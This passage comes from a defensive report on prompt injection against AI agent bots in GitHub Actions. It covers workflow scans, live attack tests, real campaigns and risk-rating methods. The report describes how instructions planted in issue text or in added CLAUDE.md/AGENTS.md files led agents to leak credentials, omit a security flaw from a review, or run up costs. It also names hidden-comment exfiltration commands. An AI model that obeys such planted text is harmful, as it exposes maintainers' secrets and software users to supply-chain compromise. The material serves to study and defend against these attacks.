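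A bot may still be open to misuse if its script checks only part of the model's answer. In Google's flawed example for sorting issues, the model returned issue numbers and the labels for each issue. The script checked the labels against a list, but it did not check that the numbers belonged to the issues it had sent to the model. According to Wang and colleagues, a stranger's issue could lead the bot to relabel a different issue or a pull request. An assessor should list every value that a script takes from a model's answer and see whether the script checks each one.

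Some common precautions don't close either path. The Gemini CLI workflow that Daelman examined put the issue's text in environment variables, which keeps a shell from running the text as a command. But the model still read the text and could follow instructions in it. Other maintainers tell the model to ignore instructions in the issue. Wang and colleagues don't count this as a safeguard, because the same model reads both the warning and the attack.

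They do recommend passing the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text through a restricted command. But Daelman reports that Aikido was able to leak credentials from workflows in which Claude had fetched the text itself. The recommendation may still help, because a model may well be less likely to follow instructions in text it has fetched than in text inside the maintainer's request. The stranger's words reach the model either way, though, so the answer to the third question is still yes.

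### A scan of 13,392 workflows

Wang and colleagues first looked at whether actions let maintainers control who may call them. Of the 1,033 actions, 453 accepted a prompt from the workflow's author, but only 21 (2%) offered an explicit control over callers. The share is at most 2.9% if we exclude the 301 actions that used no language model, since they had less need for such a control. A language model extracted these properties from each action's files, and it agreed with the researchers on 95.9% of the fields in a sample of 100 actions.

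An action without its own control can still be safe if the workflow checks who started it. To see how often that happens, the researchers scanned 13,392 workflows that used at least one of the actions. Their tool traces an outsider's text from the event that starts a workflow into a model's prompt, and from the model's output into later scripts.

It found such a path in 881 workflows. In 362 of these, an effective check kept outsiders away from the path, and the tool flagged the other 519. The researchers reviewed all 519 by hand and confirmed that 496 were exploitable, which is 3.7% of the workflows they scanned. Only 56 workflows had an effective check of their own, while 335 were protected by one in the action, and some had both. Because maintainers seldom add their own check, the action's default settings matter a great deal.

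An issue's title or body could steer 429 of the 496 workflows (86.5%). Pull request text could steer 50, comments or reviews 24, and branch names or commit messages 18. So most of the vulnerable workflows were bots that read issues, which many maintainers would consider a minor task. Of the 496 workflows, 419 had the prompt-to-script path, 103 had the prompt-to-agent path, and 26 had both.

### What "exploitable" means here

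The researchers read the workflow files to judge whether an outsider who could only open issues, propose changes or write comments could steer the workflow. The figure of 496 is therefore not a count of observed attacks. A workflow that looks exploitable may be hard to attack in practice because a secret is missing or its runs always fail.

Of the 496 cases, 343 were previously unknown. The researchers gave priority to 187 whose repositories had at least one star or one successful workflow run. The other 156 had neither, so some of those workflows may not have been in use. The researchers formally reported 85 cases through private channels. By the time of publication, they had received 26 responses from maintainers, who had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases.

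The consequences also varied. In 391 of the workflows, a stranger could affect an operation on GitHub, though many of these operations only added a label, posted a comment or edited an issue. In 307, a stranger could affect the running of a shell or a tool, and in 81, the writing of files. These groups overlap, and a stranger could not necessarily run arbitrary commands in all 307 workflows.

GitHub's AI Inference, the action behind the summary template, accounted for 79% of the cases, though it is not the most popular action. The table therefore shows each action's cases as a share of the workflows that use it, calculated from the figures Wang and colleagues report.

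| Action | Control over callers | Workflows using it | Confirmed exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex Action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code Base Action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Gemini CLI Action | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| GitHub AI Inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The two actions that restrict who can call them have by far the lowest shares, which suggests that a safe default protects many projects whose maintainers never think about who can call the action. The difference may also have arisen because many users of AI Inference had copied the same flawed template. Another possible reason is that the scanner starts from text that GitHub supplies with an event, so it probably misses some workflows in which an agent such as Claude Code fetches the issue itself.

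Ordinary scanners are likely to miss most of these cases. Four other tools each raised between 831 and 2,079 alerts on the same workflows, but none flagged more than 78 of the 496 cases, because they did not follow the model's answer into later scripts. The comparison favors the researchers' own tool, since all 496 cases came from its reports. When the researchers checked 400 alerts that only the other tools had raised, they found 13 real cases that their own tool had missed.

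### Attacks on live workflows

A scanner can show that a stranger's text reaches a model, but not whether the model will follow instructions in it. Isbarov and colleagues tested this in *GitInject*, first published in June 2026 and since revised. For every run, their software creates a public repository, installs a real workflow, submits an issue or pull request containing the attack, inspects the result and deletes the repository.

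The researchers tried eleven attacks on workflows that use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran each attack five times with each model they tested it on. They kept the providers' published configurations, except that they switched Google's to the pull_request_target trigger so that runs on outsiders' pull requests could use the project's secrets. At least one serious attack succeeded against each provider's agent.

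The most important difference was whether the outsider put the instructions in the text of an issue or pull request, or in a configuration file such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, which a project uses to tell coding agents about its conventions. Agents treat such a file as coming from the project's owners. But a review workflow often fetches the code with the proposed changes included, so an outsider who adds one of these files to a pull request can give instructions to the agent reviewing it.

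The table shows how many attacks of each kind succeeded. It leaves out an attack that only ran up the project's bill.

| Model | Through issue or pull request text | Through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
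| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in issue or pull request text, but seven followed the instructions in configuration files. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both.

One of the two configuration-file attacks made the agent reveal a credential. The other targeted its judgment in reviewing a pull request that contained a security flaw. The added file listed flaws of that type as outside the reviewer's scope, and Claude left the flaw out of its review, although it had reported the same flaw in a run without the file. Checking the job's permissions would not have warned the maintainer, because the agent didn't exceed them by leaving out a finding.

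The wording of the attacks made little difference. The researchers had a model write ten new versions of each attack and tested them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them worked when placed in a configuration file and failed when placed in a pull request description.

The researchers also tried two attacks on Claude Code on GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, and got the same results as on GitHub. But on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the credential attack succeeded in all five runs, even from the pull request description. The researchers suggest that the Hugging Face agent may not separate a contributor's text from the owner's instructions, but they did not confirm this.

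### Why five failures prove little

A result of zero successes in five runs still leaves room for a fairly high success rate. With zero successes in *n* independent runs, the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of plausible values for a proportion, is

z² / (n + z²), with z ≈ 1.96.

After five runs without a success, the upper end is 3.84 / 8.84, or about 43%. An assessor would need 73 such runs to bring it below 5%.

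Even a 5% chance of success per attempt may be too high for a bot that any stranger can start. If the attempts were independent, someone who opened 50 issues would have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of succeeding at least once. A maintainer might notice 50 strange issues, but an attempt could succeed before then.

Testing in a simulator is cheaper than running live workflows, but it can miss most of the attacks that succeed live. Isbarov and colleagues compared live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task with results from three simulators that researchers use to test agents: AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. The attack succeeded live in 14 of the combinations. AgentDojo missed ten of those 14 (71%), and the other two simulators missed all of them.

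The simulators missed these attacks because they replace the runner with a simplified imitation. For example, on a real runner, an agent can find the credential that the code-fetching step left in Git's configuration. The simulator has no such credential to find, so it records a failed attack. AgentDojo also wrongly predicted success in eight cases where a real sandbox or network restriction blocked the attack.

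InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the live results in about 80% of the combinations, more than AgentDojo did, but only because most attacks fail and these two simulators predicted that all of them would. The sample includes only 14 successful attacks, and none of the three simulators was designed for pipelines. A simulator that imitated the runner better might close much of the gap with the live results. Until one does, maintainers should test a bot in a disposable repository with the real workflow and worthless credentials.

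### Why Cline's bot complied every time

Cline's bot used Claude Opus 4.5. Khan reports that it carried out the injected request in every test, but doesn't say how many tests there were. Daelman writes that Aikido could almost always leak a privileged job token from Claude workflows that anyone could start. In *GitInject*, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 resisted both attacks delivered through issues, although anyone could start that workflow too and the agent's tools were unrestricted.

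The model might explain the difference, since Isbarov and colleagues did not test Opus 4.5. But two other Claude 4.5 models resisted, so the model's generation probably does not fully explain it.

A more likely reason is that the requests were different. The issue attacks in *GitInject* contained requests to reveal a credential or list the owner's private repositories, which a model can recognize as suspicious. The request in Khan's text looked like routine preparation for the task, and the harm was in a program that the agent ran but had no chance to inspect.

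The attack on the project's bill fits this explanation. It used a very long pull request description to keep the agent working and never asked for anything secret. It succeeded against Opus 4.7, which had resisted all the others, and cost the owner $1.11 per pull request. (Even a refusal cost $0.32, because the agent still had to read the text.)

Khan may also have adjusted the wording until it suited this one workflow, as a real attacker could. Separating these explanations would require running both kinds of request on the same models in the same workflow. Until someone runs that test, a maintainer should not assume that a model that refuses to reveal a token will also refuse a harmful request that looks like ordinary work.

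### Warnings and attempts in the wild

*PromptPwnd* appeared on December 4, 2025, 17 days before Cline added its triage bot, and Khan notes that it described the same misconfiguration. Daelman's main example was a bot that sorted issues for Google's Gemini CLI project and had access to an API key, a cloud credential and a job token. In a private copy with test credentials, a stranger's issue led the agent to publish the key and the job token in the issue's text. Google fixed the flaw within four days. Aikido said that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows of this kind. The warning proved accurate, although Aikido sells a scanner for such flaws and its test did not show that anyone had attacked a real project this way.

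Less than three months later, attackers were searching for weak workflows automatically. A March 1 advisory (Openwall, 2026) described a campaign called hackerbot-claw, which had compromised several well-known open-source projects. The attackers looked mostly for conventional weaknesses: powerful triggers, jobs that run code from outsiders' pull requests, scripts that insert unchecked text, and workflows that don't check who started them.

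In one attempt in the campaign, according to InfoQ, the attacker replaced a repository's CLAUDE.md file with instructions intended to manipulate Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the attack and began its review with a warning not to merge the change. The same kind of attack had worked on Sonnet 4.5 in *GitInject*, but the text was different, and a single case can't show that the newer model is reliable.

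In late June, researchers disclosed more workflows that did not check who had written a title or comment. *A free GitHub account was all it took to hijack Microsoft*, a summary from UT Austin RSOC, a university security operations center, lists three confirmed vulnerabilities, none of them known to have been used for theft. One, in Microsoft's Azure Sentinel repository, could expose a GitHub App key with no expiry date. Another gave control over a Google Cloud project. The third, in the database project Apache Doris, let an attacker extract credentials with a single comment on a pull request.

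The largest documented attempt took place on September 1, 2026, when somebody posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories, including those of Homebrew, Podman and MLflow. The first 77 appeared within 43 minutes and the other six in the next two minutes. These figures are from *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026), which summarizes The Register's report on findings by the security company Radware. A Brazilian news report, *Ataques em massa miram repositórios no GitHub; 61 atingidos em 1 hora* ("Mass attacks target GitHub repositories; 61 hit in one hour"; Jornal 24 Horas, 2026), gives 67 instead of 77, but only 77 fits the total of 83.

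Each post contained a command that would send the runner's environment variables to the attacker. The command was in a type of comment that GitHub doesn't display, so a maintainer who read the issue in a browser would have seen nothing unusual. But a workflow receives the full text, and one with a script injection flaw would run the command, letting the author of a post run code in the project's automation.

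Radware found the campaign while studying prompt injection, but the posts targeted ordinary shell scripts, not language models. An assessor who checks only agentic workflows would miss the kind of bot this attacker was looking for.

The posts came from 74 accounts, but Radware suspects that one person was responsible. Many of the accounts had a genuine history of software development, and Radware thinks the attacker had probably taken them over. A rule that blocks new or empty accounts would not have blocked those accounts.

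Radware found evidence in the logs it examined that the command had run in two cases. It could not tell whether the attacker had gained write access or changed any code. Owen adds that most of the repositories had since closed or fixed the problem, though Radware could not confirm this for all of them.

### Better models or better workflows

One view is that steering is a weakness of today's models that better ones will remove. The *GitInject* results partly support this view. The newest Claude and GPT models in the study resisted configuration files that had steered their predecessors. The workflows and text were the same, so the model must have made the difference. Newer models have since come out and may do better still.

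The opposing view is that the workflow's design is the problem. In a direct comparison in *GitInject*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a request in a pull request description but followed the same request in a configuration file. The model was the same, but the agent's software gave the two texts different levels of trust. The same pattern appeared in ten of 14 comparisons across the seven models that followed requests in configuration files.

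Isbarov and colleagues doubt that model improvements will reliably close this route. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model they tested, followed both malicious files, though two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend in either direction. A project's configuration file is useful only because the agent obeys it. If an outsider can supply the file, the agent has to recognize a bad instruction in a place where its developers told it to expect good ones. The researchers add that providers keep introducing new kinds of files that agents trust.

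The evidence favors treating the workflow as the main problem, for two reasons that hold however good models become. First, a model that follows its instructions perfectly can still let a stranger influence the workflow. Someone who wants a labeling bot to mark an issue as urgent can describe an urgent bug that doesn't exist, with no hidden instructions for the model to detect. The stranger can then steer any later script that acts on the label. Second, ordinary scripts can have the same weakness, as the September campaign showed, and better models won't fix them.

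A better model still lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, so an assessor can record which model a bot uses and how it performed in tests. That record goes out of date when the model, its tools or its prompt changes. The answers to the three questions stay the same until there is a change in who can start the bot, what it reads or where the text goes.

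## Rating the risk by authority instead of by task

A project with several bots usually can't fix them all at once, so its maintainers need a rating that puts the most dangerous ones first. Bots with almost the same task can pose very different risks. Cline's triage bot and GitHub's corrected summary template both read a stranger's issue and post a reply. Cline's bot could reach publishing credentials, while GitHub's template, if nobody has added to it, can do little worse than post a misleading comment.

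### Three ratings of the same bot

Most people would judge a bot's risk by imagining it doing its task badly. A triage bot might apply the wrong label or give an unhelpful answer, and a maintainer can correct either in seconds, so the risk looks low.

A more careful assessor would look up the job token's permissions in Moazen and colleagues' ratings, which cover public repositories and are a minimum for private ones. The table groups their ratings of write access.

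| Rating | Write access to | Examples of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Code, deployments | Adding a backdoor, altering what the project deploys |
| High | Packages, pull requests, security findings, workflow controls | Replacing a package, merging a malicious change, hiding a vulnerability |
| Medium | Check results, commit statuses, attestations, published pages, artifact records, Copilot requests | Faking a passed test, defacing a website, using up a paid quota |
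| Low | Issues, discussions, code quality findings | Spam, misleading posts, false quality reports |

They rate read access as low risk, except for access to security findings and alerts about vulnerable dependencies, which they rate as medium because these reveal weaknesses an attacker could use.

Cline's triage bot had a token that could read the code and write to issues. Both permissions are in the table's lowest class, and Cline described the workflow's permissions as limited. An assessor who used the table would therefore have given the bot the same risk rating as one who looked only at its task.

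| Basis of the rating | Corrected summary template | Cline's triage bot, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Low: a poor summary | Low: a wrong label or a poor answer |
| Job token's permissions | Low: write access to issues | Low: write access to issues |
| Worst reachable action | Low: a misleading comment | Critical: a release to users |

The two bots differ only in the worst action each can reach. The permission ratings are reasonable for the job token, which is all they cover. Moazen and colleagues exclude stored secrets, personal access tokens and identity tokens from their analysis. At Cline, the dangerous path ran through a shared cache to credentials that belonged to another job.

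Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) blames "too many permissions", but the excess was in the agent's tools, which let it run commands and edit files. An assessor who included the tools in the rating would have been warned, but would still have had to trace what those commands could lead to in order to find out whether it was anything worse than a stolen API key.

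The severity of a past incident is also a poor guide to risk. The unauthorized Cline release was rated low severity because of what the attacker chose to install, and the next attacker may choose something worse. The command-line tool had around 90,000 downloads a week, according to a report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Snyk points out that the attacker could instead have targeted the editor extension, which had more than five million installs, many of them set to update automatically.

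### The lethal trifecta

Several rules of thumb are quicker to apply than a full trace. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can write text that leads an agent with all three to collect the private data and send it out.

Willison's trifecta describes data theft, so it can miss a bot on a public repository that has no private data to steal but can still change the code. Isbarov and colleagues apply it to pipeline agents, which makes sense if a job token counts as private data. But then almost every agent that answers strangers' issues has all three properties, so the trifecta doesn't distinguish the few that can publish from the rest.

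Willison advises removing one of the three, and the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection that runs into 2026, he praises OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for doing this with fixed restrictions on network requests instead of another model's judgment. This protects private data well but does less for a pipeline, because a triage bot has to communicate with GitHub to do its task, and the code and the cache are also on GitHub.

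### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which Microsoft recommends for checking a bot's inventory, builds on the trifecta and on an older rule for the Chromium browser. It widens "communicate externally" to include changing state, such as by pushing code or writing to a cache. Meta intends to limit agents to two of the three properties in a single session until someone can reliably detect prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

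This fits pipelines better, but the verdict on Cline's bot depends on what counts as a sensitive system. The bot read strangers' text and could change things. It had no publishing credentials, and the only secret passed to it was the API key for its model. If the maintainers had kept that key out of the job, they might have concluded that the bot had only two of the properties. Meta writes that an injection into such an agent has "no meaningful impact", yet the path through the cache would still have been open.

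In the rule's defense, a cache that feeds a release job seems to be a sensitive system itself, which would mean the bot had all three properties. But nobody can tell which caches feed release jobs without tracing them, so the rule works well only after someone has traced them. Meta doesn't offer the rule as a replacement for least privilege, and notes that it doesn't address excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes.

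Human approval, Meta's fallback, may also be weaker than it sounds. Willison discusses a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the requests they reviewed. Only 13.6% refused it, whereas Anthropic's automatic checker would have blocked 89% of those commands. But the testers were answering repeated requests during a coding session, and a maintainer who approves one release a week may well check more carefully.

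### Excessive agency

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes lists of common security risks, defines excessive agency in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* as damaging actions that follow from a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. The definition applies whatever caused that output, so it covers mistakes as well as attacks. The entry lists the causes of the risk as excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy.

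OWASP's rule is the clearest warning of the three about Cline's bot. It advises against open-ended tools, such as one that runs any shell command, and sorting issues doesn't require such a tool. The bot also acted without anyone's approval.

But "excessive" means more than the task needs, which is a poor measure of how bad the result could be. An unnecessary tool in a repository that publishes nothing is a much smaller problem than the same tool next to a release pipeline. A release bot may have no unnecessary permissions and still be the most dangerous program in the project. Reviewers looking for excess could also easily overlook the cache, which the maintainers had neither chosen as a tool nor granted as a permission.

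OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list in August, in which excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that a vote among practitioners made up three quarters of each score. The remaining quarter came from 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify.

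Prompt injection stayed in first place because of the vote. Ranked by incidents alone, it would have missed the top ten. OWASP says fewer successful attacks reach the public databases because security teams work hard to prevent injection. That may be true, but the incident count would also be low if practitioners overestimated the risk. Either way, an industry-wide ranking doesn't show how risky a particular bot is. OWASP's design advice is more useful for that. It advises designers to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the system so that "nothing important breaks" when it happens.

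### Keeping impact and likelihood apart

A better rating uses what the assessor has already learned from the inventory, the trace and the questions about each trigger. Two questions determine the impact:

- What is the worst action the bot can reach?
- Can anybody undo the harm?

Two more determine the likelihood:

- Who can steer the bot?
- How many barriers stand between that person and the worst action?

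Impact is low if a maintainer can completely reverse the harm, as with a wrong label. It is high if the bot can change code or expose a credential, but maintainers would have a fair chance to stop the harm before it spreads. It is critical if the bot can deliver code to other people's computers or release private data, because nobody can undo either. Cline deprecated the unauthorized version, for example, but that did not help people who had already installed it.

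Likelihood is high if anyone can steer the bot without having to get past a barrier. It is medium if strangers can steer it but have to get past a barrier, or if only known contributors can steer it. It is low if several separate barriers protect the worst action, or if the only people who can steer the bot could do the same harm without it. A project can set different thresholds, as long as it uses the same ones for all its bots.

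A barrier here means something that still works when the model does exactly what the stranger wants. A script that accepts only labels from a fixed list is a barrier, and so is a cache that the bot can't write to. A model's tendency to refuse strange requests helps but isn't a barrier, so the assessor should record it separately. A barrier counts only if it is on the attacker's path, and Cline's approval requirement for production releases wasn't on that path.

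Two barriers that fail for the same reason should count as one. If the same tired maintainer approves both a change and the release that contains it, the second approval adds little protection.

| Bot | Worst reachable action | Can anybody undo it? | Who can steer it | Barriers | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected summary template | A misleading comment | Yes | Anyone who can open an issue | None | Low | High |
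| The documentation bot that Microsoft observed | Malicious code in visitors' browsers | No | Anyone who can open an issue | Acceptance of the proposed change | Critical | Medium |
| Cline's triage bot, January 2026 | A release to users | No | Anyone with a GitHub account | None on the path | Critical | High |

Multiplying the two ratings into one score discards information the maintainer needs, because two bots that require different responses might get similar scores. The summary bot is likely to post something silly one day, and deleting the comment is enough. The documentation bot is less likely to cause harm, but nobody could repair that harm afterward, so its maintainers have to act in advance.

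The impact rating is also more trustworthy than the likelihood rating, because it comes mostly from facts about credentials and workflows that an assessor can check. Likelihood depends on what attackers will try and how a model will react, much of which the assessor has to guess.

### A numerical example

Suppose strangers make n attempts a year to misuse a triage bot. Each attempt has a chance s of steering the bot, and if it does, a chance q that the path to the publishing credentials then works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is

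1 − (1 − s × q)ⁿ.

The inputs in this table are invented and don't describe any real bot.

| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of steering the bot | Chance that the path works | Chance of at least one compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 5% | 50% | About 40% |
| A model ten times harder to steer | 20 | 0.5% | 50% | About 5% |
| The same harder model, with ten times as many attempts | 200 | 0.5% | 50% | About 39% |
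| The path removed | 20 | 5% | 0% | 0% by this path |

At the starting point, each attempt has a 2.5% chance of success, so the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The better model lowers the risk considerably, and a maintainer who can switch to one should. But opening an issue takes almost no effort, and an attacker who tries ten times as often cancels nearly all of the improvement. If the maintainer removes this path to the credentials, the number of attempts no longer matters, though any other path would need its own calculation.

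We can also require a person to approve the final action. If that person missed dangerous requests as often as the testers in Anthropic's study, the chance of a compromise would fall only from about 40% to 35%. An attentive reviewer would do much better, which is a reason to ask for approval rarely and only for actions that matter.

A model ten times harder to steer is plausible. Willison reports that Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 injection attempts against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, and none succeeded. The Wilson interval from the previous section puts the upper end of the plausible success rate at about 0.5%. But the attempts came from only 72 scenarios. If attempts from the same scenario tend to end the same way, 72 is closer to the real sample size, and the upper end rises to about 5%.

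Willison would like to believe the result but wants more independent confirmation. One remaining worry is that a package's instructions could tell the agent to use a second, malicious package to download some files before running the tests. To the agent, this looks like ordinary preparation, much like the request that worked on Cline's bot.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Real attempts don't behave this way.

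When Isbarov and colleagues repeated their attacks on GitHub, every run of the same attack had the same outcome. This suggests that a given text tends to either always work or always fail on a given bot, so repeating it unchanged adds little to the chance of success. In the extreme case, 20 copies of one attack count as a single attempt, so the chance of a compromise in the example drops from 40% to 2.5%.

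A persistent attacker, however, raises the chance of success by learning from each failure and changing the text. These failures may not need to be public. Khan tested the flaw in a copy of Cline's repository with a personal API key, and a criminal could do the same until something worked. The first issue the maintainers saw might then be almost certain to steer the bot. In the example, only the path could then still fail, so the chance of success would be about 50%, or higher if the path fails at random and the attacker can try again.

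The same invented inputs can therefore give anything from 2.5% to 50% or more, depending on how the attacker behaves. The harder model offers less protection against this attacker than the table shows, because private attempts don't count toward the 20. Removing the path gives 0% in every case. For this reason, an assessor should use such numbers to compare possible fixes, not to predict how often a bot will be compromised.

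### Does a worst-case rating mark every bot as critical?

Rating bots by authority can make all of them look critical if the assessor considers only their connections, which give an upper bound on each bot's authority. For example, before GitHub restricted the shared cache, one release job that used it could have put every bot in the repository in the top class. A maintainer can't tell from such ratings where to start.

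Rating by permissions doesn't entirely avoid this problem either. Moazen and colleagues examined 42 jobs with excess permissions and rated about 59% of the cases as high or critical severity, though they had deliberately chosen jobs with something wrong.

The objection is much weaker once the assessor has narrowed the trace by reading the code along each path. The likelihood rating then separates the bots that remain. If ten bots are critical because of one shared cache, the maintainer can lower all ten ratings at once by stopping the release job from using that cache.

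### Is a reachable action a likely one?

Attacks on these bots often fail, as most did in the live tests by Isbarov and colleagues. A maintainer with two bots that can reach the same credentials should therefore start with the one that strangers can steer most easily.

Low likelihood is a good reason to fix other problems first, but a weak reason to leave a critical path open indefinitely, because the likelihood can change without anyone touching the project. It did when GitHub changed its cache rules, and it could also change if a vendor replaces the model or a researcher publishes a new technique.

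### Can a small project afford the analysis?

A volunteer with two free evenings a month can't do a full assessment, which requires tracing dozens of workflows and repeating the work whenever GitHub changes a rule.

A small project can instead start from a design that leaves less to analyze. GitHub says that separating reading from writing in GitHub Agentic Workflows adds only one extra job. Cline's *GitHub Integration* now provides a ready-made workflow in which only people with write access can start the agent, and the job that runs it can't change the repository or its issues. Neither requires the maintainer to design anything, although Cline's workflow lacks the old triage bot's automatic replies to strangers.

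For existing bots, three questions take a few minutes each:

- Can an outsider start the bot or write text that it reads?
- Can that text lead to commands on the runner, through a model's tools or through a script?
- Does the repository hold, or can any of its jobs obtain, a credential that can publish software or that works in other repositories?

A bot with three yes answers deserves a full trace, and the others can wait. Cline's triage bot would have qualified. The SpotBugs workflow would have too, if the second question also covers code that an outsider proposes. The check would not have caught the attack on changed-files, where the outsider altered an action that the projects already trusted and so did not need to steer a bot with text.

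## Separating reading from writing

The last step of the assessment is to reduce the bot's authority. A bot that labels new issues has to read strangers' text and change the issue, but one job doesn't have to do both. A maintainer can run the model in a job that can't change anything, then have a second job make the change using fixed rules and no model.

### The labeling bot in two jobs

Suppose a project sorts new issues with five labels, and the bot may apply up to three of them to each issue. The rebuilt bot works like this:

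1. A stranger opens an issue, which starts the workflow.
2. The reading job sends the issue's title and body to a model and asks it to choose from the five labels. The job token has no permissions, because the event supplies the title and body.
3. The reading job passes the model's answer on as a short piece of text and ends.
4. The writing job starts on a fresh runner with a job token that can write to issues. A script checks the answer, then either applies the labels or leaves the issue for a maintainer to sort.

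The script accepts an answer only if it is a list of at most three items, each exactly matching one of the five labels. It takes the issue number from the event, so the model can't affect which issue the script changes.

The writing job also has to be protected from the reading job. It shouldn't run files that the reading job produced or reuse a cache that the reading job can write to. It should pass the answer to the shell as a separate value, as GitHub's corrected summary template does.

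| | Reading job | Writing job |
|---|---|---|
| Job token | No permissions | Write access to issues |
| Secrets | The model's API key, if the provider requires one | None |
| Model | Yes, without tools | No |
| Input | The stranger's title and body | The model's answer, and the issue number from the event |
| Worst result | A wrong answer | Wrong labels on the new issue |

Even a stranger who completely controls the model can only choose among the answers that the script accepts. If the script accepts up to three of five labels, there are 1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26 possible answers, including no label. This is close to the narrow capability that GitHub doesn't offer, except that the maintainer's script, rather than GitHub, enforces the limit.

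The short list also makes it hard to leak information. A choice among 26 answers carries at most log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. If the reading job could reveal a random 128-bit key, a stranger would need at least 28 issues to extract it through labels, while one comment could contain all of it.

The model's API key is the one secret that is hard to keep out of the reading job. A model that only returns text can't read the key, but an agent might, so an agent's key should be kept outside the part of the machine the agent can use.

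### Checking every value

OpenAI and Google each published a labeling workflow that restricted either the issue number or the labels, but not both. OpenAI's workflow took the issue number from the event, but in the simplified version that Wang and colleagues print, the script applies every label in the model's answer without checking it against a list. Google's example checked the labels against a list but accepted any issue number.

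Google's mistake is easy to make in a workflow that sorts many issues at once. Gemini CLI's *Automation and triage processes* describes an hourly workflow that looks for issues that are unlabeled or still labeled as needing triage. If one answer covers several issues, the model has to pair each label with an issue number, and the script has to check both the label and the number.

Let I be the set of issues that the workflow sent to the model, and L the set of allowed labels. The script should apply label l to issue i only if

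i ∈ I and l ∈ L.

Google's script tested only the second condition. The workflow could have run the missing test without new information, because it had already fetched the issues in I. The writing job should get I from a source the agent can't alter, such as a separate job that fetches the issues.

Even with both tests, a malicious issue can influence the labels of every other issue in its batch, because the model reads them all at once and their numbers are all in I. A maintainer can prevent this by sending each issue to the model separately, which requires more model calls.

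Putting reading and writing in separate steps offers less protection than putting them in separate jobs. Glama's workflow file *Gemini Issue Triage* gives the step that runs Gemini an empty GitHub token, with a comment that the analysis of untrusted input gets no credentials. This precaution is sensible, but an earlier step in the same job uses the job token to fetch the project's labels, so an agent that could run commands might still find the token on the runner.

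### Results that don't fit on a list

Many bots produce something longer than a label. Khelifi and colleagues classified what GitHub Agentic Workflows produce and found that 41.7% open a new issue or discussion, 39.6% respond in an existing thread and 29.9% change the repository through a commit, pull request, merge or release. (Some do more than one of these.)

A script can limit the length of the summary bot's comment, remove links and make sure the comment goes under the right issue. It can't check the text against a list of acceptable paragraphs, so a stranger may still get the bot to post something false.

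Code is harder to check. The writing job can reject a change that is too large or that touches workflow files, but it can't recognize every backdoor. It should open a pull request instead of changing the main branch, so that a person decides whether to merge the change. The design still helps a great deal because the agent can't push anything itself, but the project's safety now depends on how carefully that person reads the pull request.

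Maintainers often write such limits into the model's instructions. Khelifi and colleagues found that 76.7% of the workflows specify which files, repositories, actions or kinds of change are allowed. For example, a triage workflow for an app called Thaw tells the model to apply exactly one priority label to each bug. Such an instruction prevents ordinary mistakes, but text written by a stranger may override it. If the writing job's script enforced the same limit, it would hold regardless of what the model read.

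### What defenses cost a pull request reviewer

A bot that reviews pull requests needs more freedom than a labeling bot, so its maintainer has to combine several weaker defenses. Isbarov and colleagues tested some of these against nine attacks on reviewing bots. They also gave the bots five ordinary review tasks to see which of them each defense broke. They ran every task and attack five times under each defense.

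| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | What still succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything |
| Not storing the checkout credential | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four manipulated reviews, theft of Gemini's API key, running up the bill |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four manipulated reviews, running up the bill |
| Removing Markdown files from the fetched code | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Both attacks through the pull request's text, running up the bill |
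| Filtering by author | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this test |
| Advisory-only permissions | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything, though the bot could no longer merge changes |
| The first three defenses together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | One manipulated review, running up the bill |
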